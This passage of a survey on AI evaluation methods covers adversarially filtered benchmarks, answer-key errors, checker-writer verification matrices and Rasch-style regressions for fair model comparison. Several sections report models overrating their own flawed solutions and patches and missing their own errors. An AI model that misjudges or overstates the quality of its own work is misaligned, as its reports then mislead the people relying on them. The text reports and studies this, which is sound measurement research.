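A may also have failed because it lacks some knowledge or always misreads a certain kind of question. Suppose these lasting gaps cause half of its failures. On a fresh run, A fails those 150 questions again and solves about 65% of the other 150, so it scores 33%. If B's gaps lie elsewhere, B still scores 49%, although the two models are equally good on the full pool. Filtering on B's failures instead would have put A ahead.

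| Why A failed | A, run used for selection | A, fresh run | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Half lasting gaps, which B does not share | 0% | 33% | 49% |
| Half lasting gaps, all of which B shares | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Only lasting gaps, which B does not share | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Experimenters should never score the run they used to select questions. They should also report which models they used for selection, because a fresh run removes the effect of chance failures, but the test still contains too many questions that those models consistently fail.

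### HellaSwag: one model writes, another filters

The best-known early case is *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a test of everyday reasoning built from video captions and how-to articles. Each item gives the start of a passage and four possible endings, one real and three written by a language model.

The method came from an earlier test, *SWAG* (2018). In each round, a filter learned to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and the program replaced the wrong endings that the filter identified easily. The filter combined four small models that used only features of style, such as an ending's length and most common words. Its accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance.

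BERT, a much stronger language model from Google, soon scored over 86% on the test, close to the human score of 88%. BERT still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues hid the start of each passage, so it had largely learned to recognise machine-written endings that the weaker filter had missed.

For *HellaSwag* they replaced both models. OpenAI's original GPT wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large, the bigger of two versions of BERT, filtered them. Two comparisons show that both changes mattered:

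- **Generator.** With endings from *SWAG*'s older language model, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering went on. With GPT's endings it fell below 30%, where guessing gives 25%.
- **Filter.** When the smaller BERT-Base filtered the how-to items, BERT-Large still scored 63% on them. A filter is evidently much less effective against models stronger than itself.

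On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, which was still the best score of any model. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a test made to be hard for BERT had become hard for every model. They retrained BERT-Large from its starting point in each round, so its final score doesn't come from a run used for selection.

The filtering may still have put BERT-Large at a disadvantage, even though it came first. It led an older model, ESIM+ELMo, by about 28 points on *SWAG* but by only 14 on *HellaSwag*. Some of that narrowing would happen on any test hard enough to push both models towards guessing, so the scores can't show whether the filtering hurt BERT-Large in particular.

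GPT's score is also hard to interpret, because GPT wrote the test's wrong endings. It scored 41.7%, slightly above the 40.5% of BERT-Base, which is about the same size. Writing the wrong endings could have given GPT a small advantage, or BERT-Base could have scored lower because it is closely related to the filter.

### What filtering does to a ranking

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested for such a penalty directly. They filtered each of four existing tests with 18 models in turn. Two, MNLI and SNLI, are about whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

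To filter a test, the researchers trained the filtering model briefly on the task and fitted many simple classifiers to its internal representations of the items. They then removed the items that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such items remained. They retrained all 18 models separately and evaluated each one on every filtered test. The results form a matrix much like a cross-evaluation, with the filtering model in place of the model that wrote the test.

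Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and SNLI this is partly noise, because the filtered scores were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. On the two multiple-choice tests, where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

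The penalty for the filtering model is much harder to attribute to noise. When a model took a test that the same pretrained model had filtered, it usually fell several places and never rose. If the changes were random, models in the middle of the ranking would have risen about as often as they fell. Bad luck in a single training run can't explain the drop either, because Phang and colleagues trained the models they scored separately from the ones that did the filtering. The gaps are lasting and come from the shared pretraining.

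Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote while trying to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. On those questions, most models scored about as well as guessing, but a separately trained RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing. If the questions had merely been too hard for it, it would have scored near the guessing rate too. Phang and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they had only two target models to compare.

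### Broken questions pass the filter too

A model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose 3% of the candidate questions have wrong keys, and the filtering model solves 90% of the sound ones. Out of 100 candidates, it fails about 9.7 sound questions. If it never matches a wrong key, it also fails all three broken ones, which then make up 24% of the filtered test. With a better model that solves 97% of the sound questions, the broken ones would make up 51%. These figures are lower when models make the same mistake as the key, as *Silencer* showed they sometimes do, but the remaining questions still need more careful checking when the filtering model is stronger.

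Both filtering experiments show signs of this. After the first filtering of the video captions in *HellaSwag*, people picked the real ending only 60% of the time, because many of the supposedly wrong endings were plausible. Zellers and colleagues had workers replace those endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and Phang and colleagues found that these labellers agreed less on the items left by stronger filters. Some of these items may be hard but sound, and others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

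Humanity's Last Exam used several frontier models to filter its questions, and only those that stumped the models went on to expert review (*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*). The research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes this audit and attributes the errors to the selection method. That is plausible, but without an audit of the questions the models had solved, nobody can tell how much of the 30% is due to the filter.

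### Can such questions still measure ability?

Filtered questions can still be good ones, provided that people who know the subject can answer them. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that checks this. It uses an extension of the Rasch model in which each question also has a discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability:

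log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A question that people answer correctly more or less by luck, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", has a discrimination near zero. After fitting this to the answers of people and models together, Sung and colleagues calculate

AdvScore = margin × (1 + discriminability) / (1 + disagreement)

The margin is the predicted success rate of skilled humans minus that of skilled models, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. Discriminability is the discrimination converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement measures how much the predicted success rates of the most skilled humans differ, and so penalises questions that are probably ambiguous.

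| Test | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

AdvQA, a set of questions that people wrote for the study, is hard for models, easier for skilled humans, and separates strong from weak answerers well. So a test can be adversarial without being mostly noise. But AdvQA ranks first on AdvScore partly because Sung and colleagues used that score to reward its writers.

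AdvScore also does not answer Phang and colleagues' main objection. A question can have high discriminability across 172 people and ten models and still be unfairly hard for the model whose failures were used to select it. Detecting this would require comparing that model's result on each question with the result expected from its overall ability.

Questions aimed at old models also become less adversarial for newer ones. TrickMe had the highest AdvScore of the four tests with 2020's models, but its score had fallen sharply by 2024, and the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022.

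### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, presents the newest test of this kind. The test measures how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout.

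Kelly and colleagues admitted a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They name the models as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The selection took place in May and June 2026.

This filter is much looser than one run of one model. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, a single attempt has a 5% chance of letting that question in. With five such models and twenty attempts in total, the chance is 64%. A question that gets in this way usually drew only one or two errors, so even if the experimenters had scored the selection runs, the five models would have averaged about 92% instead of 95%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models answered each prompt six times in the final test, so the published scores seem to come from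 fresh runs.

These features of the design control for bad luck, but not for lasting gaps in a model's abilities. The five models probably didn't contribute equally either. If Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, solves 80% of simple questions and the others solve 98%, a given simple question has a 59% chance of being included because of Flash-Lite, compared with 8% for each of the others. Google and Anthropic each had two of the five models, while OpenAI had one. If new models share their predecessors' gaps, this slightly favours new models from OpenAI.

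OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did come first, getting all sixteen answers right (four attempts at each of four prompts) in 92.4% of families, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of these three helped select the questions. The gaps are large enough that Astra may simply be more reliable. One could check this directly by grouping the families by which developer's models failed them during selection, then comparing the models within each group.

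Astra's errors also seem to be mostly lasting weaknesses. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get sixteen out of sixteen in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must be concentrated in a few. But few of these weaknesses are total, because each of the five best models solved every family at least once. Across all 18 models, mistakes in reading images account for 73% of wrong answers.

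Selection may also have raised the human score. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. If that average comes from the same answers used to select the seeds, it is too high, for the same reason that A's 0% was too low. Raters with an 87% chance of answering each question correctly would average about 91% on the seeds that passed.

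Google is running a public contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. Those versions would then include questions chosen because newer models failed them. If Astra is one of those models, its score could fall from one edition to the next without any change in the model.

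## Solutions and errors as test items

Experimenters can use a model's solutions as test items, instead of the questions it failed, and ask other models whether each solution is right or where the mistake is. The author is then the model that wrote the solution and the solver is the model that judges it, but "writer" and "checker" are clearer names here. The matrix has one row per writer and one column per checker. The problems usually come from existing tests with known answers, so the experimenters can tell which solutions reach the right answer without relying on either model.

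### Why raw accuracy misleads

If a writer is right 90% of the time, a checker that always answers "correct" scores 90% without reading anything. Two separate rates expose it:

true-positive rate = correct solutions accepted / all correct solutions

true-negative rate = wrong solutions rejected / all wrong solutions

A checker that accepts everything has a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss.

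Real checkers also lean towards accepting solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, gives the example of a language model that rejected 16.2% of the correct solutions on MATH-500 and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. This gives it a true-positive rate of 83.8% and a true-negative rate of 66.4%. The table applies these rates to 100 solutions from each of two invented writers.

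| Right verdicts out of 100 | Writer with 90 correct solutions | Writer with 50 correct solutions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 90 | 50 | 50% |
| The MATH-500 checker | 82 | 75 | 75% |

On the stronger writer's solutions, the real checker scores lower than a checker that does nothing. It also seems to perform worse on one writer's solutions than on the other's, although its two rates are the same for both.

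An early matrix shows how much raw accuracy can hide. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues had three models check answers to trivia questions. These rates are calculated from their counts for questions the checker had answered correctly itself.

| Checker | Accuracy | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 78% | 91% | 16% |
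| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 86% | 32% |

GPT-4 caught five times the share of wrong answers that PaLM-2 did, with almost the same accuracy. The F1 score, a common summary that ignores correct rejections, even puts PaLM-2 first and GPT-4 last. (PaLM-2's counts include about a hundred more verdicts than its own score on the questions allows, so its rates are approximate.)

A high true-negative rate doesn't prove that a checker finds mistakes, because the checker can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. *When Verification Fails* (2026) counts such rejections separately in tests where a model checks its own solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the counts imply that the checker rejected 75 of 129 wrong solutions but named the real error in only 19. On AIME competition problems, it rejected 117 of 173 and named the real error in 30.

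### Strong models make more convincing mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models write and check solutions. The models ranged from Gemma2-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 ordinary-language reasoning questions. Each then checked a sample of solutions from all fifteen models without seeing the right answers.

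Weak models fail on easy problems that strong models solve, so comparing all their errors would mix differences between the models with differences between the problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems that every writer had gotten wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution from each writer for each problem.

Stronger writers' errors were much harder to catch, even on the same problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a difference of 2.3 logits. Some of that gap could arise because the checker and the stronger writer are both Qwen models, but nearly all the checkers show the same trend in all three subjects. The writer's strength made much less difference for correct solutions, most of which the checkers accepted regardless of the writer.

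Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to stronger writers making fewer obvious mistakes. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in stronger writers' solutions. Shared wrong answers may also contribute. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share wrong answers, so a strong writer's wrong answer is more likely to match the checker's own. The data could separate the two causes because each checker also answered every problem 64 times. If shared answers matter, a checker should be especially likely to accept a wrong answer that it often gives when solving the problem itself.

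Problem difficulty mainly affects how checkers judge correct solutions, which they reject more often when the problem is hard. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake in its own working.

A weak writer therefore gains more than a strong one from having its solutions filtered. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged wrong. Over whole test sets, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of such gaps.

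A checker's score also depends heavily on whose errors it faces. A checker that does well on small models' mistakes may miss most of the mistakes made by a model like Claude Fable 5.2. The trend held when Zhou and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-235B and two reasoning models, but all of these are far behind today's best. *Hard2Verify* (2025) was an attempt to keep up, using solutions that the leading models of its time wrote for recent olympiad problems. It marks each step separately, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong.

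### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including sudoku, competition mathematics and science questions. They compared how models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that checkers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own.

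The same pattern could arise without any bias. Suppose every checker accepts 80% of strong models' errors and 40% of weak models' errors, and half the writers are strong. Every checker then accepts about 60% of other models' errors, but a strong checker accepts 80% of its own and a weak checker accepts 40%. Stronger checkers accept more of their own errors but no more of other models', only because strong models write more convincing errors. Lu and colleagues did not match the writers for strength, so their comparison can't rule this out.

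Their main measure, verifier gain, has a similar weakness:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

With the MATH-500 checker above, the gain is 21 points for the writer that is right half the time and 6 points for the writer that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong writer, so its gain will be small even if it judges its own work fairly.

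Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepts more wrong solutions from a writer whose solutions are worded like the checker's own, even when the two models come from different families. This supports their conclusion more directly. But strong models often reach the same correct answers, which makes their solutions alike, so similarity may partly reflect strength.

A model's errors also tend to occur on problems it finds hard. Roytburg and colleagues found that half of the earlier results on self-preference lost statistical significance once they accounted for this.

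There is still good reason to expect models to miss their own mistakes, at least when they reason at length. Phrases signalling a check, such as "wait" or "let me check", appeared in 96% of solutions by the Qwen3 models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If an error survives such a check, the model that wrote it has already missed it once and may well miss it again. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges that reasoned at length before their verdict were less likely to favour their own wrong answers.

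To separate strength from self-preference, one can fit a regression to all the verdicts on wrong solutions, with an extra term that applies only when the checker is also the writer. Henniger and Poesia used this kind of regression for models from the same laboratory.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a regression of this kind for questions about medical images. The same method would suit the matrix by Zhou and colleagues well, since the problems are already matched.

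Another way is to use a neutral judge. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models judge which of two short Python programs was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own program to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also preferred Haiku's in 63.4% of them. Only the 11.8-point difference could be self-preference, and it disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and documentation and renamed the variables. Haiku also favoured documented code when judging two other models' programs, so it seems to favour well-documented code rather than its own code as such.

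The models could hardly have knowingly favoured their own work, because they barely recognised it. When shown a single program and asked whether they had written it, they had a balanced accuracy of between 49% and 58%.

### The same error in two places

The strongest control keeps the error itself fixed. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake once in the model's own reply and once in the user's message, then let the model continue. The problem and the wrong working were identical, so neither the difficulty of the problem nor the subtlety of the error can explain a difference. Tsui measured that difference as

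blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply / success rate when it is in the user's message)

where success means reaching the right final answer. In one example, a model's reply to 1 + 1 already contained the answer 3, and the model simply stopped there. When the user's message contained the same answer, the model corrected it.

The test has three parts: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models that do not reason before answering.

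Like the ratio in *Silencer*, this measure exaggerates the difference between weak and strong models. On the hardest part, Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 38.2% of the time with the user's error and 8.0% with its own, a blind spot of 79%. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 87.7% and 57.6% of the time, a blind spot of 34%. Yet both models' success rates fell by about 30 points, and the drops in log-odds were also similar, at 2.0 and 1.7 logits.

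The result partly reflects where the error appears, not just how well models judge their own work. When the error comes from the user, the model starts a new reply, in which disagreeing is natural, but when the error is in its own reply, it has to interrupt itself without being asked to check anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually fix the mistake once prompted to look again. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers without corrections.

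Reasoning models, which learn from examples full of corrections, had little or no blind spot. On the school problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better with errors in its own reply (91.6%) than with errors elsewhere (88.9%). The average of 64.5% is therefore a poor guide to today's leading models, which reason before they answer.

Tsui also limits the claim to the roles in a conversation. The model didn't write the inserted error in either condition, and moving the error changes both who seems to have written it and where it appears.

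### Inserted and natural errors

An inserted error may be much easier to notice than a natural one. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 97.4% of the school problems with inserted errors in the user's message. The models and problems differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models could have caught. Even that bound may be too high, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

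Training gives another hint that inserted errors differ from the errors models make themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on inserted errors did not produce self-correction. It tests models separately on each kind of error, because skill with one need not carry over to the other.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, inserted no errors and asked for a judgement every time. Models wrote patches for real software bugs, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The models then rated each patch for correctness, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where they had written it. Their score is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one.

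| Where the model rates its own patch | Chance of ranking a working patch above a failing one |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Next reply in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The models mostly overrated patches that failed. When they rated another model's patch as though it were their own earlier reply, the figure stayed at 0.99, so position in the conversation alone can't explain the drop. Just telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias either. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge of its own patches, but a caption names GPT-5, so it is unclear which model was used.

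The 0.99 is surprisingly high for natural errors, given that the models in Tsui's test could fix so few of their own mistakes. But recognizing a wrong patch is easier than repairing it, and many of the failing patches may have been plainly broken. A fresh conversation might help much less with subtler errors. It still removes the effect of the conversation itself, and most matrices of writers and checkers already present every solution in a fresh conversation. If their diagonals still show an excess of accepted errors after allowing for the strength of the writer, shared gaps in knowledge are a more likely cause than bias toward an earlier reply.

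## Statistical models and designs that make success rates comparable

Most of the experiments compared averages, and each average combines the effects of several causes. A regression on the individual answers can separate most of these effects, because the causes affect different cells of the matrix. The simplest such regression is the Rasch model that Xu and colleagues fitted in *MathDuels*, and the other terms can be added to it one at a time.

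### Building the regression

In the invented example from the first section, models A, B and C solved each other's items and skipped their own. The simplest regression gives each solver one ability and each author one level of difficulty:

log-odds of success = solver's ability − author effect

In the regression fitted to that table, A and B are equally strong solvers, C is about 0.4 logits weaker, and A's items are about one logit harder than B's. The plain averages had wrongly put A in the lead.

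One author's items also differ in difficulty, so the next term is each item's difficulty relative to the author's average. A handful of solvers provide little evidence about any single item, so statisticians treat these relative difficulties as random effects. They assume that the difficulties of an author's items follow a bell curve around the author's average, and they estimate its width. The estimates for items with little evidence end up close to the average.

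The penalty in *MathDuels* has the same effect. A penalty of strength λ corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√λ logits, which is 1 logit for λ = 1 and 3.2 logits for λ = 0.1. A random-effects model instead estimates the width from the data. It also pulls each item's difficulty towards its author's average rather than towards a common zero, so the pull no longer shrinks the differences between author ratings. The result still depends on the assumed bell shape when an author has many items that every model solved, because those answers can't show how easy the items are.

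Treating items as random also changes what the result measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions asked from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. A cross-evaluation is usually meant to estimate the second, since few people care about one particular set of thirty problems.

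The own-author term applies only on the diagonal. In the example, the regression predicts that C would solve 67% of its own items. If C actually solved 80%, its own-author advantage would be 0.69 logits.

A same-family term does the same for items written by other models from the solver's developer. *Play Favorites* includes both terms in a regression on the ratings that nine models gave one another's answers. It sets the family term to zero when a model judges its own work, so the two terms don't overlap.

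If all the models come from only two developers, the regression can estimate only the average family advantage, not a separate one for each developer. Suppose one developer's models do one logit better on each other's items. The success rates would be the same if the other developer's models had that advantage instead, and the first developer's models were one logit better as solvers and wrote items one logit easier. Adding a third developer makes separate estimates possible.

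The last term is the interaction between author and solver, again as a random effect. Without it, the software treats a hundred answers in a cell as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about the own-author advantage, and the error bars come out too narrow. If ordinary cells typically miss their predictions by 0.3 logits, C's 0.69 is a little over two such deviations, so it's suggestive but not overwhelming. The full regression is

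log-odds of success = solver's ability − author effect − item's difficulty relative to the author's average + own-author advantage + same-family advantage + interaction

| Term | What it takes out of the comparison of solvers | What the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Author effect | Credit for facing easy items or skipping hard ones | Solvers that answer several authors' items |
| Item difficulty | False precision from treating an author's items as equally hard | Several solvers per item |
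| Own-author advantage | A head start on one's own items | A filled diagonal |
| Same-family advantage | A head start on relatives' items | A developer with at least two models |
| Interaction | False certainty from the particular authors who took part | Several items per cell |

A 70% success rate on thirty items has a standard error of 0.40 logits, so an interaction of 0.3 logits would be too small to detect in any one cell of *MathDuels*. All 342 cells together could still reveal the typical size of such interactions.

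More elaborate versions of the Rasch model don't always help. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tried adding a discrimination parameter and a guessing rate for each question. With 172 models as test takers, neither version predicted answers better than the Rasch model. One ability per solver isn't always enough, though. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two separate abilities, general reasoning and safety. A matrix that mixed mathematics problems with harmful requests would need to estimate both abilities for each solver.

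Some evidence suggests that this kind of regression ranks models better than averages do. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted one to results from nine benchmarks for AI agents, where many models had no results for some of the tests. They then compared the regression's ranking and the ranking from plain averages with the rankings on four benchmarks left out of the fit. Average agreement was 0.79 for the regression and 0.46 for plain averages, where 1 means identical order. Each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the regression did better on all four benchmarks.

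### How many models the regression needs

With n models and an empty diagonal, the matrix has n(n − 1) cells. The regression has n abilities and n author effects, but only the differences between them matter, so it has 2n − 1 independent main effects.

| Models | Cells | Main effects | Cells left to test the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | None, and one effect too many |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
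| 5 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 19 | 342 | 37 | 305 |

With three models, there is only one check of the additive model, which compares two sums of log-odds. The log-odds for B on A's items, C on B's and A on C's should add up to the same total as those for C on A's items, A on B's and B on C's, because each sum includes every solver and every author once. In the invented example the totals are 2.50 and 2.48, so the additive model fits. But a single check can easily pass by chance, and a failure doesn't show where the problem is. According to *ARRMA*, psychologists who study groups in which everyone responds to everyone else ask for at least four members.

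Filling the diagonal, where each model takes its own test, adds n cells and therefore n degrees of freedom. Estimating one average own-author advantage uses one of these and leaves n − 1 for testing whether the advantage differs between models. Estimating a separate advantage for each model uses all n, so each term fits its cell exactly. The data then can't be used to tell whether C's extra 0.69 logits come from authorship or from an ordinary interaction that happens to fall in that cell.

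### Hard items and broken ones

The regression has no term that distinguishes hard items from invalid ones, so any item that no model solves gets a high difficulty estimate.

Broken items also lower a strong solver's log-odds of success more than a weaker solver's. Suppose a tenth of an author's items are broken and every solver fails them. A strong solver that succeeds on 90% of the sound items succeeds on 81% of all the items, and a middling solver drops from 50% to 45%. In log-odds, the strong solver loses 0.75 and the middling one 0.20. The author gets credit for writing harder items than it did, and the strong solver seems unusually weak on that author's items.

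A large pool of solvers helps find wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models and about 21,000 multiple-choice items. Their version of the Rasch model gives each item a ceiling, the success rate an arbitrarily strong model would reach. A low ceiling can mean a wrong key, an ambiguous question, or a question too hard for even the best models.

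They therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once with it at 0%, and flagged the item if the 0% version fitted better. This happens when stronger models match the answer key *less* often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those without a clear best answer, 95% had wrong labels.

That figure relies on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' opinions on each item. Neither the method nor the check would therefore detect an error that strong models share. A matrix with nineteen solvers also provides much weaker evidence than 114 models do.

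How hard an item looks is another clue to whether it is sound. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) had models pick the harder of two problems and converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. This method needs no answer key, and on 1,876 algebra problems the scores correlated at 0.80 or more with human difficulty labels. An item that looks easy but that no model solves is worth checking by hand early, though some of these items will turn out to be sound, like the short colouring problem in *MathDuels*.

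### Putting different matrices on one scale

New AI models appear every few months, so experimenters will want to compare a matrix from January with one from June. They can't do this if the two matrices share no items and no solvers. Statistical software may still print a comparison, but as Hardy and colleagues explain, it would come from the statistical model's assumptions and not from evidence.

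One way to link two matrices is to have all solvers in both answer the same outside items, called anchor items. If a January model solves 70% of them and a June model 50%, the January model is ahead by 0.85 logits. With 100 anchor items the standard error is about 0.30, so this difference would be clear, but a difference of half a logit would not be.

An independent panel provides the other link by answering both sets of authors' items. It can make success rates comparable even in a matrix of two models, as C's answers did for A and B in the first section. If a panel solves 60% of B's items and 40% of A's, A's items are 0.81 logits harder. The mirror cells differ by 0.98 logits, so A leads B as a solver by the remaining 0.17. Models make good links because they can answer every item. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) contrasts this with human testing, where it is rarely feasible.

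*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) links results through both shared items and shared models. Nine reference models answered every anchor item 40 times, which fixed the items' difficulties, so only a new model's ability has to be estimated on the same scale. If the anchors are too easy or too hard for the new model, a search program writes items that the model solves about half the time. The nine reference models answer those items too, which places the new items on the original scale.

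Items that a model solves about half the time are the most informative about its ability. One answer to such an item carries about as much information as 25 answers to an item that the model solves 99% of the time. The forty attempts also help to separate luck from a real mismatch. A strong model may fail an easy item once by chance, but if it fails 38 times out of 40, it has a specific problem with that item.

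The weak point is the panel's range of ability. A solver three logits below the model under test solves only about 5% of the items that the model solves half the time. Results from a panel of such solvers would barely distinguish hard items from impossible ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *RankLLM* that difficulty ratings depend heavily on which models are in the panel. With a panel of only large models, 58% of questions were rated overly easy, while with panels of small or medium models, over 30% were rated impossible. Mixing the sizes removed most of these extremes. The panel in *The Token Games* had only three solvers, all much weaker than the best contestants, so it was better suited to comparing the models that wrote the puzzles than to measuring the difficulty of the hardest puzzles.

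### Items that favour one solver

Both links assume that an item is equally hard for everyone with the same ability. Psychometricians call violations of this assumption differential item functioning. To test for it, they estimate the item's difficulty separately for two groups, use anchor items to put the estimates on the same scale, and check whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would explain.

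Such items can be very common. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the same benchmark items in English and other languages. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty, as did 32% of those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The average absolute shift was more than a logit in both. Noise alone would make this average greater than zero, so the shares of significant items are safer to rely on.

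The test is partly circular because it needs unbiased anchors to find the biased items. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checks its choice of anchors by simulating data with planted biased items and counting how many end up among the 40 anchors. In its worst case, all the biased items lean the same way. This is a particular problem for cross-evaluations, since items that all favour the same solver look just like higher ability.

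Testing single items for a single pair of models takes a lot of data. With 40 attempts by each model at an item they solve about half the time, the difference in log-odds has a standard error of 0.45, so only gaps of about 0.9 logits or more would be detectable. Among 500 items, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 25 by chance. It is more practical to pool all items by one author, as the interaction term in the regression does.

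### Mapping solvers and items

Grouping items by author assumes that authorship is what matters. The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, looks for patterns without such labels. It places every solver and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

log-odds of success = solver's ability − item's difficulty − distance between solver and item

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Items close together on the map tend to suit the same models. Within several tasks, items with the same correct answer grouped together.

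In a task about who is lying, for example, the items whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no" formed separate groups. One model got all 122 "yes" items right and all 128 "no" items wrong, and another did the reverse. Each model had probably given a single answer to every item.

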